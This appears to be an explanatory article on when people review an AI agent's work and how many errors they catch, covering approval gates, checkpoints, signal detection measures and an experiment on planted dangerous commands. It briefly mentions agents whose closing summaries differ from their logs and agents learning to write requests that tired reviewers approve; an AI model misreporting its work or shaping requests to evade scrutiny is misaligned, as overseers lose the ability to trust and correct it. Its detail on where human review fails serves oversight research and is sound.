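# When people review an AI system's work, and how many of its errors they catch

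## At what points can a person review an AI system's work?

Human review of an AI system's work, which laws and company guidelines mostly call human oversight, means that a person inspects what a system intends to do, is doing or has done, and has some power to stop, correct or reverse it. This is fairly simple with a chatbot, which produces text for the reader to judge. It is harder with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as an email account, a browser or a bank's payment page, so its errors can be actions as well as words. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release cannot cover everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to choose their own steps, and that people therefore have to judge an agent's actions while it runs. The European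 Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems, intervene in them and override them, which they can do at quite different moments.

An invented case makes the moments easier to compare. The owner of a small firm gives an agent a morning's office work: sort 120 new messages, book a flight and a hotel for each of two trips, and pay twelve invoices. One of the messages is a forgery in the name of the firm's printing company, announcing a change of bank and giving a new account number. The agent treats it as genuine, replaces the number in the supplier list at 11:19, and sends €2,400 to the wrong account at 11:20. The firm's bank releases outgoing transfers at 6 p.m., and the owner can cancel them until then. The firm's cleaning company has also written to announce a new account, but that change is real, so the agent is right to pay the cleaners there.

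### Before the agent acts

The owner can first review the system's work before a task exists, by setting a standing rule, which is an advance decision to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions. Suppose the owner wrote a rule in the spring that lets the system pay known suppliers up to €5,000 without asking. The printer is a known supplier, so the forged payment goes through. A rule to ask whenever an account number differs from the last one used would have held it back. In both cases the owner started the review months early and judged a category of payments without seeing any invoices.

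Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has permission rules of this kind, and they can interfere with other checks. In its "auto mode", an automatic classifier vets the agent's commands in place of the user. Some rules would let commands skip the classifier, so the software suspends those rules until the user switches to another mode, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explained in August 2026. In programming and elsewhere, a rule that allows a class of actions also removes later chances for someone to review one of them.

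In plan approval, a person approves the agent's intended steps once, before the agent carries out any of them. The agent starts the review by submitting its plan. In the mailbox case, the owner reads perhaps ten lines, including "update supplier details from incoming messages". An owner who has heard of invoice fraud may stop at that line, but can't see the forged number because the agent has not yet opened the message. The owner can also correct the plan. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review tool in which people edit the plan or an email draft, and its designers consider such local corrections a larger benefit than the pause. In the mailbox case, it would be useful to add a step to telephone any supplier whose bank details change.

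Rules and plans share the weakness that their effects come after the person has stopped thinking about them. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the same problem in aircraft. Navigation data that a pilot enters before taxiing may not affect the flight until many hours later, and the longer the delay, the less likely the crew is to detect an error, because memory of the entry fades. On long flights, a relief crew may be monitoring the results of entries that other people made.

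### While it works, and afterwards

At an approval gate, the agent may not take an action until a person approves it. The program starts the review by sending the owner a request to pay €2,400 to the printer, at the account ending 4471. This is the first time the owner is shown the wrong account number while the money is still in the firm's account. The request must also show the old number for the new one to mean anything to the owner.

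How often the gate closes is a matter of design. If it covers only bookings and payments, the owner answers 16 requests that morning; if it covers the sorting of messages too, 136. Before the change to auto mode, Claude Code by default asked its users before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that with so much clicking people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a condition the company calls approval fatigue. Designers therefore try to make the agent ask less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent should ask a person if any one of three conditions holds:

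- p < τ, where p is the estimated probability of success and τ is a confidence threshold
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions
- cost > B, where B is the sum the agent may spend by itself

The printer's invoice triggers the gate on cost if B is €1,000, but may not trigger it at all if B is €5,000. The agent has misread the situation, so its estimate of success is probably high. Whether the list of irreversible actions includes a transfer that the owner can cancel until six depends on who drew it up.

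A checkpoint is a scheduled pause in a long task at which a person checks the work done so far. If the owner has set one for noon, the owner then sees all twelve payments in one list, with the two changed account numbers perhaps a few lines apart. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batches of this kind because people can judge related actions together. By noon, the agent has already sent the forged payment to the bank, but the bank has not yet paid it out. If the owner had put the checkpoint between preparing the payments and sending them, it would have worked much like one large gate. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also provides for unscheduled reviews, which can be requested by the agent or started by an orchestrator, the program coordinating the work, when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

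Under passive monitoring, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. Once the change to the supplier's account number appears in the moving log, the owner has one minute to notice it and interrupt before the payment. An owner who follows the log closely sees more than at any gate, including the forged message and how the agent interpreted it. But agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

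In post-action review, a person inspects the results or records after the agent has acted. If the owner does this the same afternoon, cancelling the transfer can still fix a mistaken payment. By the end of the month, when the real printer sends a reminder, the evidence is nearly conclusive but the money is gone. Mitchell and colleagues advise checking an agent's closing summary, such as "twelve invoices paid, no problems", against the raw logs of what the agent did, because the two can differ.

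### Consent and exception

Aviation designers dealt with a similar choice decades earlier, and their terms are still used. Under management by consent, the machine waits for permission before it begins a new phase or takes a critical action. Under management by exception, it acts unless the person overrules it. The Airbus A320 was designed to use management by consent when leaving cruising altitude, so it would not start its programmed descent until the pilot enabled it. Otherwise, flight computers mostly worked by exception, following the programmed route until a pilot changed it.

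Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace the idea of reviewing only exceptions to business management. In 1911, Frederick Taylor recommended that managers read only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked departures from past averages. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines, later placed such arrangements on a ten-level scale, which the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reprints. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts, and at level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human.

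An approval gate is clearly level 5, so it works by consent. Passive monitoring works by exception, and the pace of the work determines how much time the person has to veto an action. Plan approval is harder to classify because the person consents to the plan as a whole but usually oversees each part by exception. A standing rule can set up either arrangement for later, depending on whether it tells the agent to ask or to go ahead.

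A survey of 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation found a strong preference for consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. They moved towards exception under high time pressure or high workload, and for less critical tasks. Most of the pilots (78.2 percent) said that automation had surprised them at some time, and substantial numbers complained that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Their stated preferences cannot establish how many errors they would notice under consent or exception.

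Consent may protect people less well than they expect. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, the instruction contained incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and let the machine proceed, especially when time was short. They were most likely to miss cases in which the automation did more than they expected. They could refuse, but the displays gave poor feedback and the pilots struggled to predict what the system would do next.

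### What else changes when the review moves

The mailbox case shows how much moves along with the moment of review.

| Point of review | Decisions the owner faces | Time available | Where the €2,400 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | A handful, covering months of work | As long as the owner likes | Not yet owed |
| Plan approval | One | As long as the agent waits | In the firm's account |
| Approval gate | 16, or 136 if sorting counts | As long as the agent waits | In the firm's account |
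| Checkpoint at noon | One list of twelve payments | Six hours before the bank pays | Sent, but the owner can cancel |
| Passive monitoring | No separate decisions, one continuous watch | One minute before the agent pays | In the firm's account, then sent |
| Post-action review at month's end | One set of records | No deadline that still helps | Gone |

No two rows differ only in timing. If the firm replaced its approval gates with a review of payments at the end of the month and found more forged invoices, the later date might have little to do with it. The person checking would now have the printer's reminder, read one statement instead of 136 requests, and be in no hurry. Because the rows also differ in information, workload and stakes, an experimenter has to hold those constant to measure the effect of timing alone.

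Dekker and Woods put four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot in front of a mock radar display for a future system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. In the scenario, one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting a climb. One controller proposed taking control of all incoming traffic at once, but the others objected that this would be unmanageable. Controlling only the nearest aircraft seemed risky because nobody could say what those behind would do. A general warning seemed useless while the silent aircraft's intentions were unknown. After discussing these options, the controllers decided not to intervene.

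Across this and related incidents, the researchers found that an early intervention had to be broad, since it was unclear which aircraft the problem would affect, and a late one had to be narrow and drastic, since little time remained. Choosing when to step in therefore also meant choosing how. The evidence is a small group's reasoning, with no hard time limit and no count of errors, so it cannot show whether early or late intervention works better. It does suggest that changing when a review happens also changes what the reviewer can do.

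A later review also leaves more to undo. Refusing a payment at the gate delays it, but at noon the owner has to cancel a transfer and correct the supplier list. Correcting a machine's course can be harder than stopping it. Olson cites a study of pilots in highly computerised cockpits in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, rather than taking manual control. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an agent's user is usually also its overseer, and has to judge whether each step is safe while pursuing their own goal, which for the owner is getting the invoices paid.

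The wish to get the work done can bias a reviewer, but stopping good work also does harm. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes this harm in a test where the supervisor is an AI model rather than a person. The model sees each irreversible action just before the agent takes it and may intervene once per run. The model is told that letting the agent make a mistake counts against it, and that intervening in a run that was going to succeed can break the agent's work and also counts against it.

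The owner of the mailbox is in much the same position with the two changed account numbers. Refusing both stops the forgery but leaves the cleaners unpaid, while approving both pays the cleaners but loses €2,400. Counting only the forgeries stopped would make refusing both look perfect. Each point of review therefore needs two measures: the share of the system's errors that people catch there (the catch rate) and the share of its correct work that they wrongly stop (the false-alarm rate).

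## How are catches and false alarms measured?

A person's review of one of the system's actions has four possible outcomes. Objecting to an error is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Objecting to correct work is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. The objection counts as the positive response, so it is a hit when the mailbox owner refuses to pay the forged invoice and a false alarm when the owner refuses to pay the cleaners.

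Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong, an error prevalence of 2 percent. A reviewer looks at all of them and objects to 60 percent of the errors and 5 percent of the correct actions.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 12 hits | 8 misses | 20 |
| Correct actions | 49 false alarms | 931 correct acceptances | 980 |

The catch rate, H, is 12 out of 20, or 0.60, and the false-alarm rate, F, is 49 out of 980, or 0.05. The reviewer objects 61 times and is right 12 times, so only about one objection in five is justified. That proportion depends heavily on prevalence. If half of the 1,000 actions were wrong, a second reviewer with the same H and F would make 300 hits and 25 false alarms, and more than nine objections in ten would be justified. A manager who saw only the objections might think the first reviewer careless and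 the second excellent, although both are equally good at telling right actions from wrong ones.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. This reviewer judges 943 of the 1,000 actions correctly, while someone who approved every action without reading it would get 980 right.

### Ability and readiness to object

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because they are better at telling errors from correct work, or because they object more readily to everything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s. They assume that every item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Errors arouse more on average, but the amount varies at random, so a genuine change of bank account may look more suspicious than a forged one. The reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold.

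Two formulas turn H and F into measures of ability and readiness:

- sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0 because half of the curve lies below its middle. A proportion of 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average impression from an error and the average impression from correct work. At d' = 0, the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct work. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting, and a negative c means they object readily.

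For the reviewer above, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d' is about 1.90 and c about 0.70. If this person grows tired of holding up good work, c might rise to 1.20 while d' stays at 1.90. Then z(H) = 0.95 − 1.20 = −0.25 and z(F) = −0.95 − 1.20 = −2.15, which give an H of about 0.40 and an F of about 0.016. The reviewer can still tell errors from good work as well as before, but now catches 8 of the 20 errors instead of 12. False alarms drop from 49 to about 15, so accuracy rises from 94 to 97 percent even though the reviewer misses more errors.

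The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar warning using a memory test. One person recognises 84 percent of the faces they have seen and mistakes 16 percent of new faces for ones they have seen. Another recognises 98 percent of the faces they have seen but makes that mistake with 50 percent of new ones. The first person's accuracy is 84 percent and the second's is 74 percent, but d' is about 2 for both. The entry also says that testing people on only one kind of item is a surprisingly common mistake. An oversight experiment that contained only errors would make the same mistake.

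The formulas have limits. A reviewer who catches all 25 errors has an H of 1, for which z has no finite value, so researchers usually substitute a slightly lower rate, such as 24.5 out of 25. The simplest form of the theory also assumes that the bell curves for errors and correct work are equally wide. And when there are few errors, the measured catch rate is imprecise. A result of 12 catches out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, which is one reason experimenters plant errors instead of waiting for real ones.

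Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, and they ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and which affect the readiness to report an error. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. Scoring a reviewer on unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness, which isn't necessary for an error such as a wrong account number. Suppose a hiring program shortlists men and women at equal rates but rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. A reviewer who objects to the shortlist scores a hit if the standard is equal treatment of qualified applicants, and a false alarm if it is equal selection rates.

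*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. What the researchers told participants beforehand and how the screen presented the information both significantly affected how well they detected errors. Changing when people review an AI system's work often changes both of these factors.

### Longer explanations and a lower threshold

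*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of a changing criterion, but its overseers were five language models, and no person judged the same items. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. The overseer saw the candidates, some customer reviews and the recommendation, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. Half of the recommendations failed one requirement, and one of the reviews the overseer saw always revealed the fault.

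The researchers kept all of this fixed and varied the procedural trace, a written account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its answer. Each overseer's prompt had either no trace, a short summary, a walk-through of every requirement, or a walk-through that also claimed to have rechecked the requirement at issue. The models caught at least 99 percent of the errors at every level of detail, but the traces changed how often they rejected correct work. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the false-alarm rate rose from 39 percent without a trace to 60 percent with the most detailed one, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The worst model went from rejecting 58 percent of correct recommendations to rejecting 96 percent.

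The false alarms occurred partly because the models could not match reviews to restaurants. Adding the restaurant names reduced false alarms considerably, but three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the trace grew longer. The other two, both made by Anthropic, changed little.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the criterion but did not change sensitivity. The shift in criterion is well supported, since the rise in false alarms persisted whichever of the 19 tasks they left out. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker because the errors were so easy to find. Without the restaurant names, the miss rate fell from 1.4 percent to zero, a difference of about four judgements out of 285, and the estimate of d' depends on the correction for perfect scores. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot show how a long trace affects the detection of a well-hidden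 error.

They also calculate that if half of the items are wrong, the extra suspicion a detailed trace causes is worthwhile only if a miss is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. But few organisations would keep an agent that was wrong half the time. If 2 percent of items were wrong, the same rates would add about 206 false alarms per 1,000 items and prevent, on average, 0.28 of a miss. A miss would then have to be more than 700 times as bad as a false alarm.

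### When errors are rare

That calculation assumes that H and F stay the same when errors become rarer. This is doubtful for human reviewers because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In an artificial version of airport baggage screening, observers looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent of displays did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did.

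If people reviewed an agent's actions in the same way, they would catch a smaller share of its errors as the agent improved. Cutting the agent's error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the catch rate from 84 to 70 percent. Fewer errors would still get through, about 3 per 1,000 actions instead of 16, because the agent would make far fewer of them. Applying these figures to payments and emails is speculative, though, since the observers were searching pictures.

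Training does not remove the prevalence effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in people who had just learned to search bags. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* plots results from radiologists beside those from untrained observers. In both groups, misses rise and false alarms fall as targets become rare, which is what a higher criterion would produce. A baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* showed an even larger gap. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see.

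Some misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" after hundreds of empty displays and sometimes press the button too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for certain circumstances. Letting people correct their last answer can fix these mistakes, but the 2013 work with airport screeners indicates that when the search is reasonably hard, people still miss rare targets more often than common ones, even with the chance to correct.

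In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) consider three mechanisms. People may raise their criterion, they may give up the search sooner, or their attention may be drawn less strongly to things that resemble the target. The right remedy depends on the mechanism, and most remedies have disappointed. Researchers have forced observers to wait before answering, shown them which parts of the picture they had not looked at, and filmed them at work, but none of these removed the low-prevalence effect.

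Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 trials, each followed by feedback on whether a T had been there. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent throughout, so the researchers attribute the gain to sensitivity. In earlier experiments, another group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

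In later experiments, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained the same kind of target. Eye tracking suggested that these trials had directed attention towards the target's features. By analogy, practice on forged invoices might help the owner of the mailbox spot another forged invoice, but do little to help them notice a hotel booked for the wrong night. Planting known errors would also complicate measurement, because it raises the prevalence of errors, which affects the catch rate.

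### What counts as a catch

Counting every objection to a wrong action as a catch can overstate how many errors reviewers find. When the owner reviews the twelve payments at noon, they may sense that something is off without identifying the printer's payment as the problem. Even if they object to that payment, their reason may be wrong, for example that €2,400 is too much for brochures. The agent can answer that objection by producing the printer's quotation, and the money still goes to the forger.

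An overseer model that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every error, even if it hasn't identified what was wrong. To check for this, Chen and colleagues recorded whether the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke, which they call a right-reason hit. About 98 percent of the hits qualified.

Reviewing a list also makes it less clear what to count. If the owner sends back all twelve payments because one looks wrong, an experimenter could score this as one hit on the list, or as one hit and eleven false alarms. This choice can determine whether a checkpoint seems to outperform an approval gate, where the owner approves or rejects each payment separately. A fair comparison uses the same unit for both, and the individual action is usually the sensible choice.

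A catch also has to come in time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight. By that measure, spotting the forgery at 5 p.m. is far more useful than at the end of the month, although both count as hits. Suppose 5 of the 12 catches in the first example came after the money had gone. The catch rate would still be 60 percent, but the rate of timely catches would be 7 out of 20, or 35 percent. The late catches might help the firm prevent a similar loss, but that is a different benefit and needs a separate count.

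### The reviewer and the whole system

H and F describe how the reviewer handles the items they see, but the agent's other actions also affect the firm. If the approval gate in the first example covers only 210 of the 1,000 actions, including 10 of the 20 errors, the same reviewer catches 6 errors and wrongly stops 10 correct actions. The reviewer's catch rate is still 60 percent, but the overall catch rate is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent.

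The narrower gate reduces false alarms from 49 to 10 and gives the reviewer about a fifth as many requests to read. The prevalence of errors among those requests rises from 2 to almost 5 percent, which may help the reviewer stay alert. A second person could then go through all the records at the end of the month. If they found half of the 14 remaining errors, the total caught would rise to 13 out of 20. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the errors the first reviewer missed are no harder to find than the others. The firm's records would also contain no trace of the 7 errors that nobody noticed.

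In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use "system" to mean the person and the machine together, and assign each its own performance. They calculate how much of the outcome depends on the person, using autonomous weapons as their example. The person's share is often low even when their formal role is important, for instance because all their information comes from the machine they are supposed to check. The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether a person contributes more by reviewing earlier or later.

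A reviewer can even have better rates in one arrangement when another arrangement has better rates as a whole. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining people with AI, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In the first, a person sees the AI's answer as advice and makes the decision. In the second, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. The researchers reconstructed this second arrangement from judgements that people had made without AI. When the AI's advice was wrong and contradicted a person's own answer, the person rejected it 80 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong in a disagreement that a second person had to settle, that person rejected its answer 47 percent of the time.

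The arrangement with the second person was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, even though the second person looks like a poor reviewer when judged on catches alone. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. When it was right but a person had disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. People who received the same correct answer as advice adopted it 34 percent of the time.

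The more accurate arrangement let more errors through. It reached the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than the advice arrangement when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more often when the AI was right. In 100 cases, it would keep roughly eight more correct answers and accept roughly three more wrong ones. An organisation would be better off with the less accurate arrangement if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer wrongly overturned.

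## How many errors do people catch when they approve each action?

At an approval gate, a person can refuse an action before any money moves and is under no deadline. How many errors people stop there depends heavily on how many requests they have already answered and on what each request shows them.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts, Claude Code's requests for approval, along with its decision to make auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

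Each of the 1,053 testers saw one planted error, and 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Chance could have moved that figure by only about two percentage points either way. About 17 percent of testers who saw the error early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The automatic classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused 6 of those it allowed.

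| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the classifier and the person, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, or one more catch for every 175 dangerous commands. To get this gain, the testers would also have to answer all the ordinary prompts.

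The gain is smaller than you would expect from the testers' overall catch rate. If they had been equally likely to refuse any of the commands, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They caught 6, or 5 percent, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. Olson describes a similar problem in cockpits, where a second crew member who confirms the first one's entries catches relatively few errors because both understand the situation in much the same way. A second reviewer adds more if they know something the first doesn't. For example, the mailbox owner may remember that the printer didn't mention changing banks when they spoke on the phone yesterday.

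### How far the 13.6 percent can be trusted

Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. Without the testers' rate, we can't tell whether they were unable to recognise dangerous commands or were reluctant to refuse any command. If they wrongly refused 3 percent of ordinary commands, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.8, which is poor. If they wrongly refused only 0.1 percent, d' would be about 2.0, slightly better than that of the reviewer who caught 12 of 20 errors in the earlier example. In that case, they could recognise dangerous commands but would need a great deal of evidence before refusing one.

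The same gap makes the decline over a session hard to interpret. If the testers' false-alarm rate stayed at 3 percent throughout, a fall in their catch rate from 17 to 5 percent would mean that d' dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2, and that they almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if false alarms fell from 3 to 0.5 percent, d' would not have changed, and the testers would only have become less willing to object. Counting how often they refused ordinary prompts early and late in the session would have shown which happened.

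Anthropic's figures from normal use don't measure how many errors people catch. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 3 percent of the commands deserved refusal, and Anthropic itself says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits, but people can reject a plan for many reasons other than danger.

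The setting may also have made the testers less careful than they would be at work, because they were using an environment built for the study and none of their own files were at risk. A programmer who believes a machine is disposable has little reason to refuse a command that would wipe it. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which can make people more careful. Anthropic's chart of the results describes them as paid developers, so they were presumably familiar with commands of this kind. The results don't show how the same people would have behaved on a project they cared about, after months of approving prompts.

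The fall from 17 to 5 percent needs particular caution, because the company does not say whether it randomised the position of the swap. If the dangerous command appeared after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would mostly be the fastest, and they might have missed the command at any point in the session. Longer sessions might also have involved different work. The classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise, but the testers could still have differed. The company also doesn't report how many people were in the early and late groups.

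Anthropic built the classifier and used the result to justify a change to its product. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A test made up of such actions would favor it more than one that included, say, a subtle mistake in a price calculation. The announcement doesn't list the commands tested or explain who chose them, so the 89 percent may not apply to other kinds of error.

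Even without a false-alarm rate, it is a poor result that 910 of 1,053 people approved a command the company considered clearly dangerous. The experiment is strong evidence that people can be asked to approve each action and still do little review. It is weaker evidence about how well they review when they have a reason to look. Anthropic still recommends that users check Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. That advice is compatible with the experiment, since a user checking a few commands they know to be risky is in a different position from a tester on their fifty-first prompt.

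The tester and the classifier both judged the command before it would have run, so the timing of the review doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Misses without many prompts

People would probably miss errors even if they had to approve actions much less often. In Olson and Sarter's simulator experiment, each pilot faced only eight conflicts, yet the pilots still often let the automation proceed.

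The conflicts concerned clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control to fly a certain route or altitude. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

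The pilots were worse at detecting implementation conflicts, especially those in which the automation did too much. Olson gives an example from the Boeing 757. When a pilot selects a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions for the old approach, because its designers assumed that the aircraft would now land from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to obey those restrictions. The pilot confirms that the computer shows the right runway but misses the deletion.

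A person who checks only that an action does what they asked won't see what else it does. In the mailbox case, the owner might approve a hotel booking after confirming the name, the night and the price. Those details would all look right even if the booking also cancelled an earlier reservation. For the owner to catch that, the approval request has to show the cancellation clearly. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page containing the evidence of an error missed it among many similar numbers.

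Automation can also take over the steps in which people would notice a mistake. Olson reports on a 1999 study, apparently the same experiment, in which an automatic system loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. The pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Similarly, an owner who types the account number from the old invoice into a payment form would discover that it had changed, but is less likely to notice if an agent fills in the form.

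*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that, besides time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. Trust in the sender is an obvious danger with the forged email, which carries the name of a company the owner has dealt with for years. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain, since one might expect a suspicious pilot to look more closely. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

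The experiment shows that careful professionals can approve a faulty action because they don't understand what it will do, which is a different problem from approving it without looking. It doesn't show that asking for consent is worse than letting the automation act unless the pilot objects, because all of the pilots worked with automation that asked for consent. Every descent contained a conflict, so the experiment provides much more evidence about misses than about false alarms.

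### Habituation and approval fatigue

People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Permission prompts encourage this because the same box and button keep appearing, and approving is almost always harmless. Security researchers were studying such prompts long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

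A request's design therefore affects how people treat it, and a careful design may slow habituation. Hossain and colleagues also cite a large 2013 field study of browser security warnings, by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Browser warnings usually interrupt people who are doing something else, and they appear only occasionally. An agent may ask the same person for permission a hundred times in a morning, so results from browsers may not predict how fast people stop reading its requests.

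Anthropic's testers may have caught less after 50 prompts because of habituation. They may also have grown tired, or concluded from 50 harmless commands that the next one would be harmless too, which is close to the prevalence effect. Changing how dangerous requests look might counter habituation, and a short break might cure tiredness. A break would not change what people expect of the next command, though. For that, designers would have to send people fewer safe requests or plant some errors. We can't tell from the experiment which of these would work.

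Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval fatigue comes from having to oversee an agent while using it. Most of the decisions are routine, and people normally make routine decisions quickly and by habit. The rare dangerous request needs slow, deliberate thought, but people do not easily switch to that in the middle of a task.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence they cite for approval fatigue is weak. It consists of a post by Anthropic about auto mode, a study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles, an anonymously written website on programming with agents, and a working paper on traps for AI agents. The vehicle study is about people with too little to do, which is almost the opposite of having to answer 136 requests. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands is more direct evidence, although it covers only single sessions.

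Mitchell and colleagues also make the much larger claim that overseeing automated systems for long periods weakens the abilities oversight requires. They cite research on other uses of automation and AI, including a study of whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. A decline during one coding session neither supports nor refutes that claim, because the testers may have been fully alert again the next morning.

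The researchers consider the objection that people will adapt to approving agents' actions, as they did to using search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect approving actions to be harder, but it is not evidence that people can't learn to do it. A better way to settle the question would be to give the same planted errors to new users and to users who have approved agents' actions every day for a year, and compare how many each group catches.

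If companies train agents on their users' approvals, careful review may become even less likely. Tired people tend to approve confident requests that are easy to skim, so the agents may learn to write requests that way, which would further discourage careful review. Mitchell and colleagues describe this potential feedback loop but don't measure it.

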